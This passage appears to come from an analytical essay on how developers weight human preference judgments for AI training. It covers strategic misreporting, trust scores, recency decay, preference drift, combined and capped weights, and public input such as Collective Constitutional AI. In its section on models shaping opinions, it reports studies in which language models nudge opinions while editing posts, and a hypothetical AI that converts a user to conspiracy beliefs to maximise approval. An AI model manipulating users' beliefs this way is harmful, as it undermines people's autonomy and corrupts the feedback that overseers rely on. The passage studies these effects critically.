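| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total value if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total value if Ana pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Ana prefers B, but A would win if everyone reported honestly. If she consistently picks the colder of two equally thorough answers, the developer concludes that warmth bothers her as much as it pleases Ben, and B wins. She is one real person who made every comparison herself, so a trust score based on identity wouldn't detect her misreporting.

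Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that max-min training can be manipulated too, since a group can attract help by appearing worse served than it is. They also show that one strategic contributor can exaggerate a preference about a quality nobody really cares about and, in the worst case, ruin the result of a method that maximises average welfare.

### What strategyproof methods cost

A rule that ignores everyone's reports is strategyproof, as *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* points out, but useless. The practical question is how much quality a developer must give up to remove the incentive to lie.

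Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method with k contributors can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Random dictatorship, which follows a randomly chosen person, is also strategyproof but can do just as badly. Suppose each of 100 people has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a shared second choice is worth 0.99 to everybody. Random dictatorship then gives an average welfare of 0.01. Real communities are rarely this extreme, because people's favourites overlap.

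Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that a developer can adjust each quality of the answers independently, for example by making them warmer without making them less thorough. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate from each contributor's comparisons how much they value each quality.
2. Work out the range of values that would be consistent with those comparisons.
3. Take the median across contributors, separately for each quality, for every combination of values within these ranges.
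4. Train the assistant to do as well as possible under the least favourable of these medians.

With k contributors, d qualities and n comparisons per person, the most that anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The method's loss compared with the best possible assistant has two parts, proportional to √(d/k) and k × √(d/n). Adding contributors shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. To keep the second part constant with ten times as many contributors, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons. These are upper limits, and the method may need less data in practice, but the paper doesn't test it on real preferences.

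Taking the median can also discard what people care about. If three people each value a different one of three qualities at 1 and the other two qualities at 0, the median for every quality is 0, so the assistant has no basis for preferring one answer over another. The average for each quality would be 1/3. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee relies on the median settling near the average as more people join, but that wouldn't happen in a community split equally into three such groups.

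A simpler way to stop exaggeration is to ignore the strength of preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that a developer can get a strategyproof rule by counting only which of the two answers each person prefers on each question. Ana would then gain nothing by pretending to dislike warmth, because she already votes for B. But like a common rating range, this rule ignores differences in what people have at stake unless the developer adds weights to reflect them.

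When answers can be checked later, a developer can give people a reason to be honest by tying their future influence to their accuracy. Hao and Duan consider a navigation service that collects drivers' reports of traffic conditions and later checks them against road sensors. The service takes a weighted average of the reports and adjusts each driver's weight according to their accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that drivers then have no reason to misreport, and that the service's total shortfall compared with the most accurate driver grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is about a tenth of what it was. If the service uses the median instead, the average shortfall need not shrink at all, because the median never gives full weight to the most accurate driver. This method can't make people honest about questions of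 value, because there is no such way to check their answers.

### Who loses under trust weights

Tournesol's list of trusted email domains favours people who belong to institutions, because it includes a Swiss university, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders, but not Gmail. Hoang and colleagues admitted in 2021 that email checks exclude most potential contributors. Vouching and the allowance reduce this bias only a little. Suppose 20 university employees and 500 tenants with Gmail addresses rate a video about eviction, and nobody vouches for the tenants. The tenants share an allowance of 4, so each has a voting right of 0.008. Each employee has a voting right of 1, which is 125 times as much, and together the employees hold 83% of the voting rights.

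Weighting contributors by population share to make up for under-represented groups can conflict with security. In the Solidago paper, Hoang and colleagues suspect that Tournesol's contributors are far from representative, and would like to give more weight to those who represent under-represented groups. They warn that attackers would then have a reason to claim to belong to those groups. A developer that recruits contributors in person has less of a problem, because it can confirm that each one is a single person without asking where they work. It still can't be sure that they will judge sincerely.

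Vouching favours the well connected. A real person whose only voucher is a fully trusted friend gets a trust score of 0.133 if that friend vouches for nobody else, and anyone whose only voucher is this person gets 0.018. Reaching full trust takes eight such friends, or thirteen if each of them vouches for five people. The scores are low because an attacker could use the same vouches to create fake accounts. They don't estimate how likely an account is to be genuine, which a trusted friend's word surely puts above 13%. Much of the burden of this protection falls on recent immigrants and others with few contacts on the platform.

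Tournesol's discount for private ratings has a similar effect. The platform lets people rate a video privately because they may face retaliation for supporting criticism of a government, an employer or a colleague, but a private rating has only half the voting right of a public one. Suppose 40 employees privately support a video that criticises their company, and 25 managers publicly oppose it. If all of them are fully trusted, the managers have 25 units of voting right and the employees have 20. Hoang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't audit private ratings, so attackers could use them to avoid detection. That is a good reason for caution, but a developer could let an independent auditor see the private ratings and then give them full weight. Private raters also lose influence without getting complete protection, because Solidago doesn't add the statistical noise that would stop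 someone from inferring a private rating from a change in a video's score.

Sincere dissent can also look like bad faith. The simulated attackers in the Solidago tests disagree with most people about nearly everything, but so might an honest minority. Solidago bases its trust scores on email addresses and vouches rather than ratings, so dissenters don't lose trust for their opinions unless other users refuse to vouch for people they disagree with. A developer that looked for suspicious voting patterns would have more trouble. If 500 members of a tenants' union follow its advice on how to judge answers about eviction, their data may look just like that of one person with 500 accounts. Yet they are 500 people with a stake in the result, and each should keep full weight. Community Notes raises similar doubts, since critics have claimed that disinformation groups coordinate their ratings there.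 A developer should therefore reduce an account's weight only on evidence that it is fake, careless or insincere, and agreement with other accounts is weak evidence of any of these.

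## Recency and how long a judgment should count

A judgment that a real person made sincerely and carefully can still mislead a developer three years later, because any of four things may have changed.

| What changed | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| People's minds | A contributor who accepted hitting dogs now thinks it is wrong | Use the new judgment, and discount the old one |
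| The membership | Landlords founded a forum, but most members are now tenants | Reweight the pool to match the present population |
| The facts | A new law bans evictions in winter | Ask again |
| The answers | The current model would write neither of the two answers | Ask again about answers it would write |

Only a change of mind is a reason to discount what a person used to value. A landlord who preferred quick evictions before the new law may still care about rent and fairness as much as before. If the developer asked about facts and values separately, as in the knee surgery example, it can keep the old values and replace only the experts' estimates. When the membership changes, the founders still hold their views but make up a smaller part of the population. Post-stratification reduces their share, whereas discounting older judgments would also reduce the weight of the few tenants who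 joined early.

Ratings of old answers can become outdated even if nobody's values change. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a system that sends each request to one of several language models and discounts old ratings because providers update their models without telling anyone. As a side effect, discounting makes the system's estimates for expensive models less certain, so it is more likely to try them again.

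### Half-lives, windows and latest judgments

The usual way to discount by age is exponential decay:

w = exp(−λ × age)

The half-life, the time in which a judgment loses half its weight, is ln(2)/λ. With a half-life of 12 months, λ is 0.058 per month, and a three-year-old judgment counts one eighth as much as a new one.

Suppose 1,000 judgments come in every month, each from a different person. The total weight settles at 1,000/λ, or about 17,300, and the sum of squared weights at 1,000/(2λ). The effective number of contributors is therefore

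(1,000/λ)² / (1,000/(2λ)) = 2,000/λ ≈ 34,600

After ten years, the developer has 120,000 judgments but only about as much precision as 34,600 equally weighted ones would give.

A sliding window gives full weight to every judgment up to a certain age and none to older ones. A window of 34.6 months is as precise as the 12-month half-life, but it spreads the weight differently.

| | Half-life of 12 months | Window of 34.6 months |
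|---|---|---|
| Effective number of contributors | 34,600 | 34,600 |
| Average age of the judgments, by weight | 17.3 months | 17.3 months |
| Weight held by the latest 12 months | 50% | 35% |
| Weight held by judgments older than 34.6 months | 14% | 0% |

Decay, which gradually reduces a judgment's weight as it ages, responds faster to a sudden change in opinion than a window, which counts only judgments made after a cutoff. But with decay, old judgments always keep a little weight. A window is easier to explain, though a judgment loses its weight all at once when it passes the cutoff.

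Neither decay nor a window replaces asking contributors again. If nobody judges a question for five years, decay reduces the weight of all its existing judgments by the same factor, so their relative weights and the result stay the same. A window shorter than five years would leave the question with no judgments.

The developer could instead keep only each person's latest judgment on each question. This removes views that people have replaced, without penalising anyone who was asked only once. But it requires records of who judged what, and it makes the result more sensitive to occasional mistakes. If a person with a stable view reports it correctly 85% of the time, their latest report is right 85% of the time, while the majority of three independent reports is right 94% of the time.

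### How often people change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

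It's unlikely that so many people revised their moral views within two weeks. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, agreement between one person's models fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions, which may have been because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone, and that reweighting suits real changes of view, while noise requires methods that tolerate errors. A recency weight would favour the last session whether participants had clarified their views or were just tired.

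OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports on ten teams that the company funded in 2023 to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, "even day-to-day". OpenAI concluded that a consultation should be thorough enough to find people's more fundamental values, and repeated often enough to detect real changes.

Differences between samples can look like changes of opinion. If a population is evenly split and never changes its mind, two random samples of 500 people will still differ by more than 6 percentage points about one time in twenty. Even if opinion did change daily, giving judgments a half-life of a few days would be a poor response, because the assistant would follow every swing. It would be better to consult people repeatedly, which participants seem to want. In one team's consultations, a clause calling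 for regular updates to the chosen policy had 85% support on average.

### Training on preferences that drift

Researchers call a change in preferences over time preference drift. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, introduced non-stationary direct preference optimisation, which puts exponential decay into the training loss:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(chosen over rejected)

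T is the current time step and t is the step when someone made the judgment. With γ = 0.95, which the researchers used in several experiments, a judgment loses half its weight in 13.5 steps.

One experiment spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps. One AI reward model chose the preferred answers before a certain step, and a different one chose them afterwards. If the switch comes at step 81, the new labels make up 20% of the data, but the method gives them 65% of the weight. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the method predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary training. In another experiment, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The method predicted preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. When preferences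 were stable, it did no worse than ordinary training.

Son and colleagues simulated all this drift and always treated the newest preferences as correct, so their experiments show that recency weights can find the latest preferences, but not that an assistant should follow them. The best γ also depends on how much preferences drift, and they assume in their mathematical analysis that the developer knows this. When preferences drift, halving the upper limit on the method's loss takes about 16 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times for standard methods when preferences are stable.

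Later work tries to forget old judgments more selectively. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, point out that someone who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. Their system chooses which model's answer to show each user and predicts how the user will rate it. If the prediction is worse than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about that answer's features and tries alternatives, but stays as confident about everything else. In tests with simulated drift on PRISM's 1,500 users, it beat sliding windows and uniform discounting by 3 to 10 points.

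Updating from feedback can still be slow. In *PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of reviews, both versions of the system lagged behind a simulated change, and one recovered poorly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes giving the model a few fresh examples so that it can infer current preferences and developers needn't retrain it after every change. All these methods depend on someone supplying fresh judgments.

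### Panics, departures and moods

Giving recent judgments more weight can turn a brief panic into a majority that lasts for months. Suppose 1,000 judgments come in each month, and 40% have long favored answer A, which recommends muzzling all dogs in public. After news of a dog attack, an extra 10,000 judgments arrive at once, 80% of them for A. If a judgment's weight halves every 12 months, A's weighted support rises to 55% and stays above half for more than nine months, even if new judgments return to 40% for A the next day. If ten years of judgments had equal weight, A would reach only 43%.

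Capping each month's total weight at that of 1,000 judgments would keep A at 42%. But if the extra contributors are real people with a lasting concern, the cap would remove most of their influence.

Discounting old judgments also reduces the influence of people who stop contributing. Suppose tenants and landlords each supply 500 judgments a month for many years, and then the tenants stop. With the same half-life, the tenants' share of the weight falls from 50% to 33% after one year and 11% after three. If they stopped because the assistant's answers neglected their preferences, their falling share will make that neglect worse.

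In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained identical copies of a model on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. Across three model families, the copies then gave different answers to 12–41% of new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. In a smaller experiment, drawing the feedback from the whole population instead of separate audiences reduced the difference from 31.9% to 3.8%. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, but the result suggests that a developer should keep collecting feedback from people who have stopped using its assistant.

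Former contributors' claims depend on whether the assistant still affects them. A tenant who judged an answer three years ago and still rents has as much at stake as one who judged yesterday, while a landlord who judged last month but has since sold her flats has little. The age of a judgment is therefore a poor measure of a contributor's claim. Former contributors have left a record of what they thought, unlike people who do not exist yet. Laws stay in force after the voters who supported them have died, but the living can repeal them. Similarly, an old judgment could stand until the people now affected have had a fair chance to replace it.

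Newer judgments may also be less considered. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to order some. Weighting by recency would favor the second request, although she made the first to restrain her later self. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) raises a related problem with ordinary feedback, which people usually give before they know how an answer worked out. A landlord may like a confident eviction plan today and regret it when the court rejects it. The developer could ask again after the outcome and give the new judgment more weight because it is better informed.

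### When the model shapes the opinions it learns from

A developer that relies on recent judgments may be measuring the effects of its own assistant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to edit people's posts on contested subjects while preserving the meaning. The edits still moved opinions in particular directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

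Small shifts can grow as people influence one another. In the paper's mathematical model, people's opinions lie between 0 and 1, and each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with the edited opinions of others. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, gives their original opinion a weight of 0.2, and sees posts that an AI has moved a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit moves an opinion from 0.50 to 0.55, but the group settles at x, where

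x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1), so x ≈ 0.64

If a developer then trains on the new opinions, the assistant may push people further. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse a model in which an AI learns from its users and they learn from it. The users treat its answers as independent evidence, although those answers partly repeat what the users told it. The group becomes confident in a false belief if

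number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Qiu and colleagues examined conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT and found that the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward when new versions of the model arrived. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred.

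Older judgments, especially those from before an assistant's release, give the developer something to compare with the new ones. But relying on them permanently also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. An AI that adds up his approval at each moment and maximises the total will convert him, because it loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step. Training on his initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, it keeps him believing them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose among a person's past, present and future preferences. Each one either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that it favoured doing nothing in many situations.

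### Slower decay for principles than for tastes

A developer might use a half-life of one year for matters of taste, such as answer length, and five years for principles, such as whether an assistant may lie. The table applies both half-lives to the earlier case, in which 40% support A and 1,000 judgments arrive each month. It assumes the records go back far enough for the weights to settle.

| | One-year half-life | Five-year half-life |
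|---|---|---|
| Effective number of contributors | 34,600 | 173,100 |
| Support for A just after the panic | 55% | 44% |
| Time for A to reach a majority if true support jumps to 80% for good | 5 months | 25 months |

Slower decay protects judgments about principles from a panic, but it also delays the response to a genuine moral change. If most people came to believe that hitting dogs is wrong, the assistant would go on recommending it for almost two years. Someone must also decide which questions concern principles, and people disagree about that. One owner may see hitting a dog as a training style, and another as cruelty.

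The developer can measure how long judgments last instead of assuming it. Suppose opinion is evenly split on two questions, one about lying and one about length, and people who answer either question twice on the same day give the same answer 90% of the time. After a year, they repeat their original answer 88% of the time on lying and 74% of the time on length. The correlation between two answers is 2 × agreement − 1, which gives 0.80 on the same day, and 0.76 for lying and 0.48 for length after a year. Dividing the one-year figures by the same-day figure removes the noise and leaves 0.95 and 0.60. At those rates, an answer loses half its value as a guide to the person's current view after 13.5 years for lying and 1.4 years for length.

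These half-lives would show how quickly people's views change, but not whether the newer views are wiser. They would also be hard to measure, because the same people have to return for later sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 completed all five sessions.

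## Combining the weights in one worked case

A developer that accepts several grounds for unequal weight has to apply them together. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to try a five-day fast, and 100 contributors compare two answers. Answer X gives the facts about fasting and leaves the choice to the user. Answer Y advises against the fast. The contributors are 60 younger users, 10 clinicians and 30 older users, from groups that make up 30%, 5% and 65% of the target population, respectively. All the younger users and clinicians choose X, and all the older users choose Y.

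The developer starts with equal weights and multiplies them by one correction at a time. Matching the population gives each younger user and each clinician a weight of 0.5, and each older user 2.17. The developer then multiplies the clinicians' weights by ten because they know more about fasting, and multiplies the weights of half the younger users by 0.2 because nobody has verified their accounts. Finally, it cuts the weight of the clinicians' judgments to a quarter because those judgments are two half-lives old.

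| Weights applied so far | Total for X | Total for Y | Effective number of contributors | How often the trained assistant gives X (β = 3, equal start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 70 | 30 | 100 | 93% |
| + population | 35 | 65 | 63 | 14% |
| + expertise | 80 | 65 | 52 | 65% |
| + trust | 68 | 65 | 44 | 53% |
| + recency | 30.5 | 65 | 56 | 9% |

The winner changes three times across the five rows, although no contributor changes their mind. The developer has a reason for every step, so it could stop after any row and defend the result.

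The size of each weight matters as much as which weights are used. Once the pool matches the population, X wins only if the clinicians' multiplier is above 7. The log-odds formula for expertise gives someone who is right 90% of the time 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, so Y would win. If the less accurate person is right only 55% of the time, the ratio is 10.9 and X wins. Few developers could measure contributors' accuracy well enough to tell these two cases apart.

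### How multiplied weights concentrate influence

The ten clinicians start with 10% of the total weight. The expertise multiplier raises their share to 34%, and the trust discount raises it to 38%, even though the discount doesn't apply to them. Each clinician now has 50 times the weight of an unverified younger user. If one clinician dropped out, X's total would fall from 68 to 63 and Y would win.

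The effective number rises from 44 to 56 in the last step, even though the developer has learned nothing new. The age discount makes the weights more even by shrinking the largest ones.

*Digital technologies and performance incentives* (2024), a study of Swiss employers, had the same problem with two kinds of weight. It warns that multiplying them can make extreme weights more extreme, and its untrimmed weights ran from 0.17 to 22.1.

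Heavy weights also caused trouble for a US election poll in 2016. Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* (2016) quotes a New York Times report on a 19-year-old panellist who sometimes had 30 times the weight of the average respondent and 300 times that of the least-weighted one. In a panel of about 3,000, he alone could move Donald Trump's national margin by a point. The Los Angeles Times, which ran the poll, replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) that his effect was often less than a point, and that another heavily weighted young black man in the panel supported Hillary Clinton. It explained that the pollsters had wanted small groups such as young minority voters to have their proper share, but conceded that a few people may not represent such a group well.

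### The order of the steps

Fixed weights can be multiplied in any order, but it matters when the developer matches the population, because that step resets each group's total to the group's share of the population and cancels any earlier change to that total. Each group in this example is unanimous, so if the developer matches the population last, Y wins by 65 to 35 whatever the other weights are.

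The right order for applying the weights depends on what each one is for. Younger people are still 30% of the population even if half of the accounts that claim to be young are fake, so the trust discount should come before the population step. The population step then raises the weight of verified younger users to make up for the discounted accounts. An expertise multiplier is meant to lift clinicians above their population share, so it has to come after the population step.

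The age discount could go in either place. If the clinicians have merely stopped contributing, they still belong to the population, so the discount should come first, and X wins by 80 to 65. If medical knowledge has moved on since they judged, their expertise is worth less, so the multiplier falls from 10 to 2.5 and Y wins by 65 to 42.5.

### Adding instead of multiplying

An additive rule starts everyone at 1 and adds limited bonuses. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, use one for panels that rate computer-generated user interfaces. A panellist's weight is proportional to

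1 + 0.5 × expertise + 0.5 × representativeness

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. Representativeness here means how well a panellist fits the intended use of the interface and how often they use such products, rather than their group's share of a population. Weights before rescaling therefore run only from 1 to 2. In a panel of five, nobody can have less than a ninth of the total or more than a third, which is why Wu and colleagues claim that the rule can't silence a dissenter.

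Suppose the developer in the fasting case gives clinicians the full bonus for expertise and older users the full bonus for representativeness. X wins by 75 to 45, and the effective number is 96. But older users, who are 65% of the population, hold only 37.5% of the weight. No choice of scores could make Y win, because Y's 30 supporters would total 60 at the highest possible weight, while X's 70 would total 70 at the lowest. The rule prevents concentration but can't correct a badly unbalanced pool. It also gives a known fake account a weight of at least 1, whereas multiplying by zero would remove it.

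A developer could combine the two approaches by multiplying the population and trust weights, which correct for the make-up of the pool, and adding a limited bonus for expertise. If the bonus could at most double a clinician's weight, X would have at most 18 + 10 = 28 before any age discount, and Y would win clearly.

The evidence for the additive rule is thin. Wu and colleagues' panellists are characters played by an AI model. Their combined ratings of 7,000 screenshots had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, compared with 0.72 for a single AI judge. When the researchers removed the weighting and a round of discussion between panellists together, the correlation was still 0.89. This test doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed, but it can't have been much.

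### Caps

The usual safeguard against extreme weights is to trim them at chosen percentiles. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives the formula

trimmed weight = min(max(weight, 1st percentile), 99th percentile)

and describes the effect as a small bias in return for much less variance. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes the same cut-offs in a survey of 5,166 Americans, where they would affect about 50 people at each end.

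Trimming at the 99th percentile doesn't change any weights in the fasting case, because ten of the 100 contributors share the largest weight, so the 95th and 99th percentiles both equal that weight. A percentile cap reduces the weights of a few extreme individuals, but not those of a favoured group this large.

A low enough fixed cap can limit such a group's weight. The survey-weighting software in R Documentation's *anesrake* has a default cap of 5, which wouldn't affect the clinicians because each has only 3.8 times the average weight after the trust step. If the developer capped weights at 4 in the table's units, X's total in that row would fall to 58 and Y would win, so the choice of cap can also determine the result.

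The result also depends on whether the developer caps each factor or their product. If the expertise multiplier is capped at 5, Y wins 65 to 43, while capping the final weight at 5 changes nothing. *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (2024) compared trimming before and after multiplication in simulated studies of treatment effects. In several of the simulations, even the best cut-off hardly changed the overall error compared with no trimming.

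Lower caps have drawbacks too. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* (2022), a paper on comparisons between medical trials, points out that they add bias and shift the population that the result describes. With population weights alone, capping older users' weight at 1.5 would cut Y's share from 65% to 56%, and the result would describe a younger population than the developer set out to serve.

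### Reporting several schemes

A developer can publish the result under each reasonable weighting scheme instead of a single figure. In 2016 the New York Times gave four teams the raw data from one Florida poll of 867 people. Gelman (2016) reports in *Trump +1 in Florida* that their estimates and the newspaper's own ranged from Clinton ahead by 4 points to Trump ahead by 1. Only Gelman's team had Trump ahead, mainly because it adjusted for party registration. He adds that the spread is smaller than it looks, because the standard deviation of either candidate's share is about 1 point. In the fasting case, X's share ranges from 32% to 70%, so no single figure would be a fair summary.

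Removing one weight at a time shows which weights change the result. When the Los Angeles Times removed its poll's adjustment for how people said they had voted in 2012, the leading candidate changed in three of 14 weeks.

Results for each group belong beside the total. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models, and weighted the results to match the census. Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did. Among people under 35, the model Magistral Medium came first in the United States and second in Britain, but among those aged 55 and over it came fifth and tenth. The overall ranking does not show this difference. In the fasting case, "68 to 65" alone likewise does not show that older users disagree with everyone else.

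### Testing how easily the result flips

The developer can also measure how much the inputs would have to change for the other answer to win. One test is to remove the most influential contributors without changing anyone else's weight.

| Weights applied so far | Winner | Fewest contributors whose removal changes the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | X | 41 |
| + population | Y | 14 |
| + expertise | X | 4 |
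| + trust | X | 1 |
| + recency | Y | 16 |

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to sites that rank language models by people's votes. Trying every possible set of votes would take too long, so the researchers estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, dropped the votes with the largest effect and refitted the ranking. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers, dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model. In both votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, they had to drop 92 of 3,355 votes to change the top model.

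If the refit changes the ranking, the ranking definitely depends on the dropped votes, but the method can miss other weaknesses. It takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, and Huang and colleagues recommend running it before publishing results. A flip means the lead is too small to rely on, not that the dropped votes were wrong.

Another test changes one weight at a time. In the last row of the table, X wins only if the clinicians' multiplier rises from 10 to above 37.6, or if their judgments are at most about a month old, given a half-life of 12 months. Changing the trust discount can't make X win, because even full trust in every younger account gives X only 42.5. Y's win is therefore robust if the developer accepts the order of the steps and the age discount, so those are the choices it should examine.

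### Different weights for different questions

Part of the trouble is that the choice between X and Y combines a question of fact (how dangerous a five-day fast is for various people) with one that is mostly about values (whether an assistant should advise adults or leave the choice to them).

As in the knee surgery example, the developer could put the first question to clinicians and the second to everyone. With current opinions and the population weights, Y would win by 65 to 35. But some older users may favour Y because they overestimate the danger, and the clinicians' figures could change their minds. The developer could also ask the clinicians how patients react to firm advice, since this is a factual matter they may know about and it bears on the second question.

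### When no scheme gives a stable answer

The obvious first step is to verify the 30 doubtful younger accounts and ask the ten clinicians again, which means contacting only 40 people. If the accounts are genuine and the clinicians still prefer X, the trust and age discounts disappear and X leads by 80 to 65. That lead still depends on a multiplier above 7, and new data cannot show how much extra say clinicians should have on a question of values. Repeated consultation also takes time and money. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

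The assistant could instead present more than one view. It might give the facts, explain why many people would advise against the fast, and say who is most at risk. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish covering the range of views people hold from matching how common each view is, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A model can also produce many different opinions that nobody in the population holds, so the developer has to check the options against what contributors said. The drawback for users is a longer and less decisive answer. Y's supporters may also feel they have lost, because listing the considerations and stopping there is in effect answer X.

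Letting users choose has the same bias. A setting that offers "facts only" or "facts and advice" suits people who want different things for themselves. It doesn't satisfy an older user who thinks the assistant should discourage everyone from fasting, including people with eating disorders who would pick "facts only". Some choices also affect third parties, as when a landlord chooses what style of advice to get about a tenant. A developer can limit what users may change. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) combines customisation with fixed guardrails against harm, but someone has to decide what the guardrails cover.

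User choice also needs a default. If nine in ten users never open the settings, the default determines which answer they get, so the developer still has to choose between X and Y for them. The developer can at least consider which mistake is easier to undo. An adult who wanted only the facts can ignore the advice or switch it off, but someone whom a warning would have stopped may find out too late that they needed it. That is a reason to make Y the default for a five-day fast, though not for a question where bad advice does more harm than no advice.

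## Who sets the weights

In the fasting case, the developer chose every multiplier and cap, but it could have let the 100 contributors vote on whether to count their answers equally or weight them to match the population. Suppose each person backs the scheme under which their own answer wins. If every contributor has one vote, equal weight wins by 70 to 30. If the developer weights the votes to match the population, matching the population wins by 65 to 35. Each scheme wins the vote that uses it, so voting doesn't settle which one is fair.

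A fair choice of weights needs a fair procedure, but that procedure must also weight its participants, and choosing those weights fairly needs another procedure, which creates a regress. Baum's point about standing, that whoever organises a vote has already decided who may vote, applies at every level. The regress can end only with a starting point that people accept for some other reason, or with someone powerful enough to set the weights without further justification.

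### Ways to end the regress

One reply is to give everyone equal weight at first, as the most plausible default, and let them vote to change the weights. Older users might have good reason to give clinicians extra weight on how dangerous a fast is, even knowing that the clinicians will sometimes outvote them. If they vote yes or no on a single change, May's theorem supports majority rule.

However, a majority can use unequal weights to entrench itself. Suppose 51 of 100 people vote to double their own weight. They then hold 102 of 151 units, or 67.5%, so they can pass changes that need a two-thirds majority, which they couldn't do before. To prevent this, every later vote on weights has to go back to one vote per person. The reply also doesn't settle who should get an equal vote. Younger users are a majority of the 100 contributors, but older users are a majority of the target population.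 With three or more schemes to choose from, majority preferences can form a cycle, and then whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

Another reply is to look for a weighting scheme that people accept from many standpoints, as Gabriel does with moral principles. A developer could ask the members of each group which schemes they could accept, then score each scheme by multiplying together the share of each group that accepts it, as Polis does with statements. The figures below are invented.

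| Scheme | Younger users who accept it | Clinicians who accept it | Older users who accept it | Product for three groups | Product if clinicians and younger users form one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population weights | 60% | 40% | 90% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Population weights and a bonus for expertise | 50% | 90% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The bonus wins only if clinicians count as a separate group. Deciding who counts as a group is itself a decision about weight, so the regress returns. The search can still rule out some schemes, such as one that gives verified accounts less weight than unverified ones, which few people in any group would defend.

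The third reply is to keep the choice open to revision, so that the first scheme doesn't have to be right. But in the fasting case, a review in which each contributor has one vote would confirm equal weight by 70 to 30 every year. If older users gave up and left, the margin would grow. Revision helps only if people outside the favoured group can start a review and decide it.

These replies work better together. A developer could choose people at random from the target population, give each one vote on the weighting scheme, let them approve departures for a stated purpose and period, and choose new people for the next review. Someone would still have to define the target population and write the questions. But a person who objected could point to the step that went wrong and ask the next group to change it.

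### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In practice, companies have ended the regress by making most of these choices themselves, even when they consulted the public. The best-documented early case is an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they asked Americans to write the principles for training a language model:

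1. A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because such people's answers had caused problems in a pilot.
2. Participants voted on one another's statements in a modified version of Polis. They had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
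3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were unclear, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.
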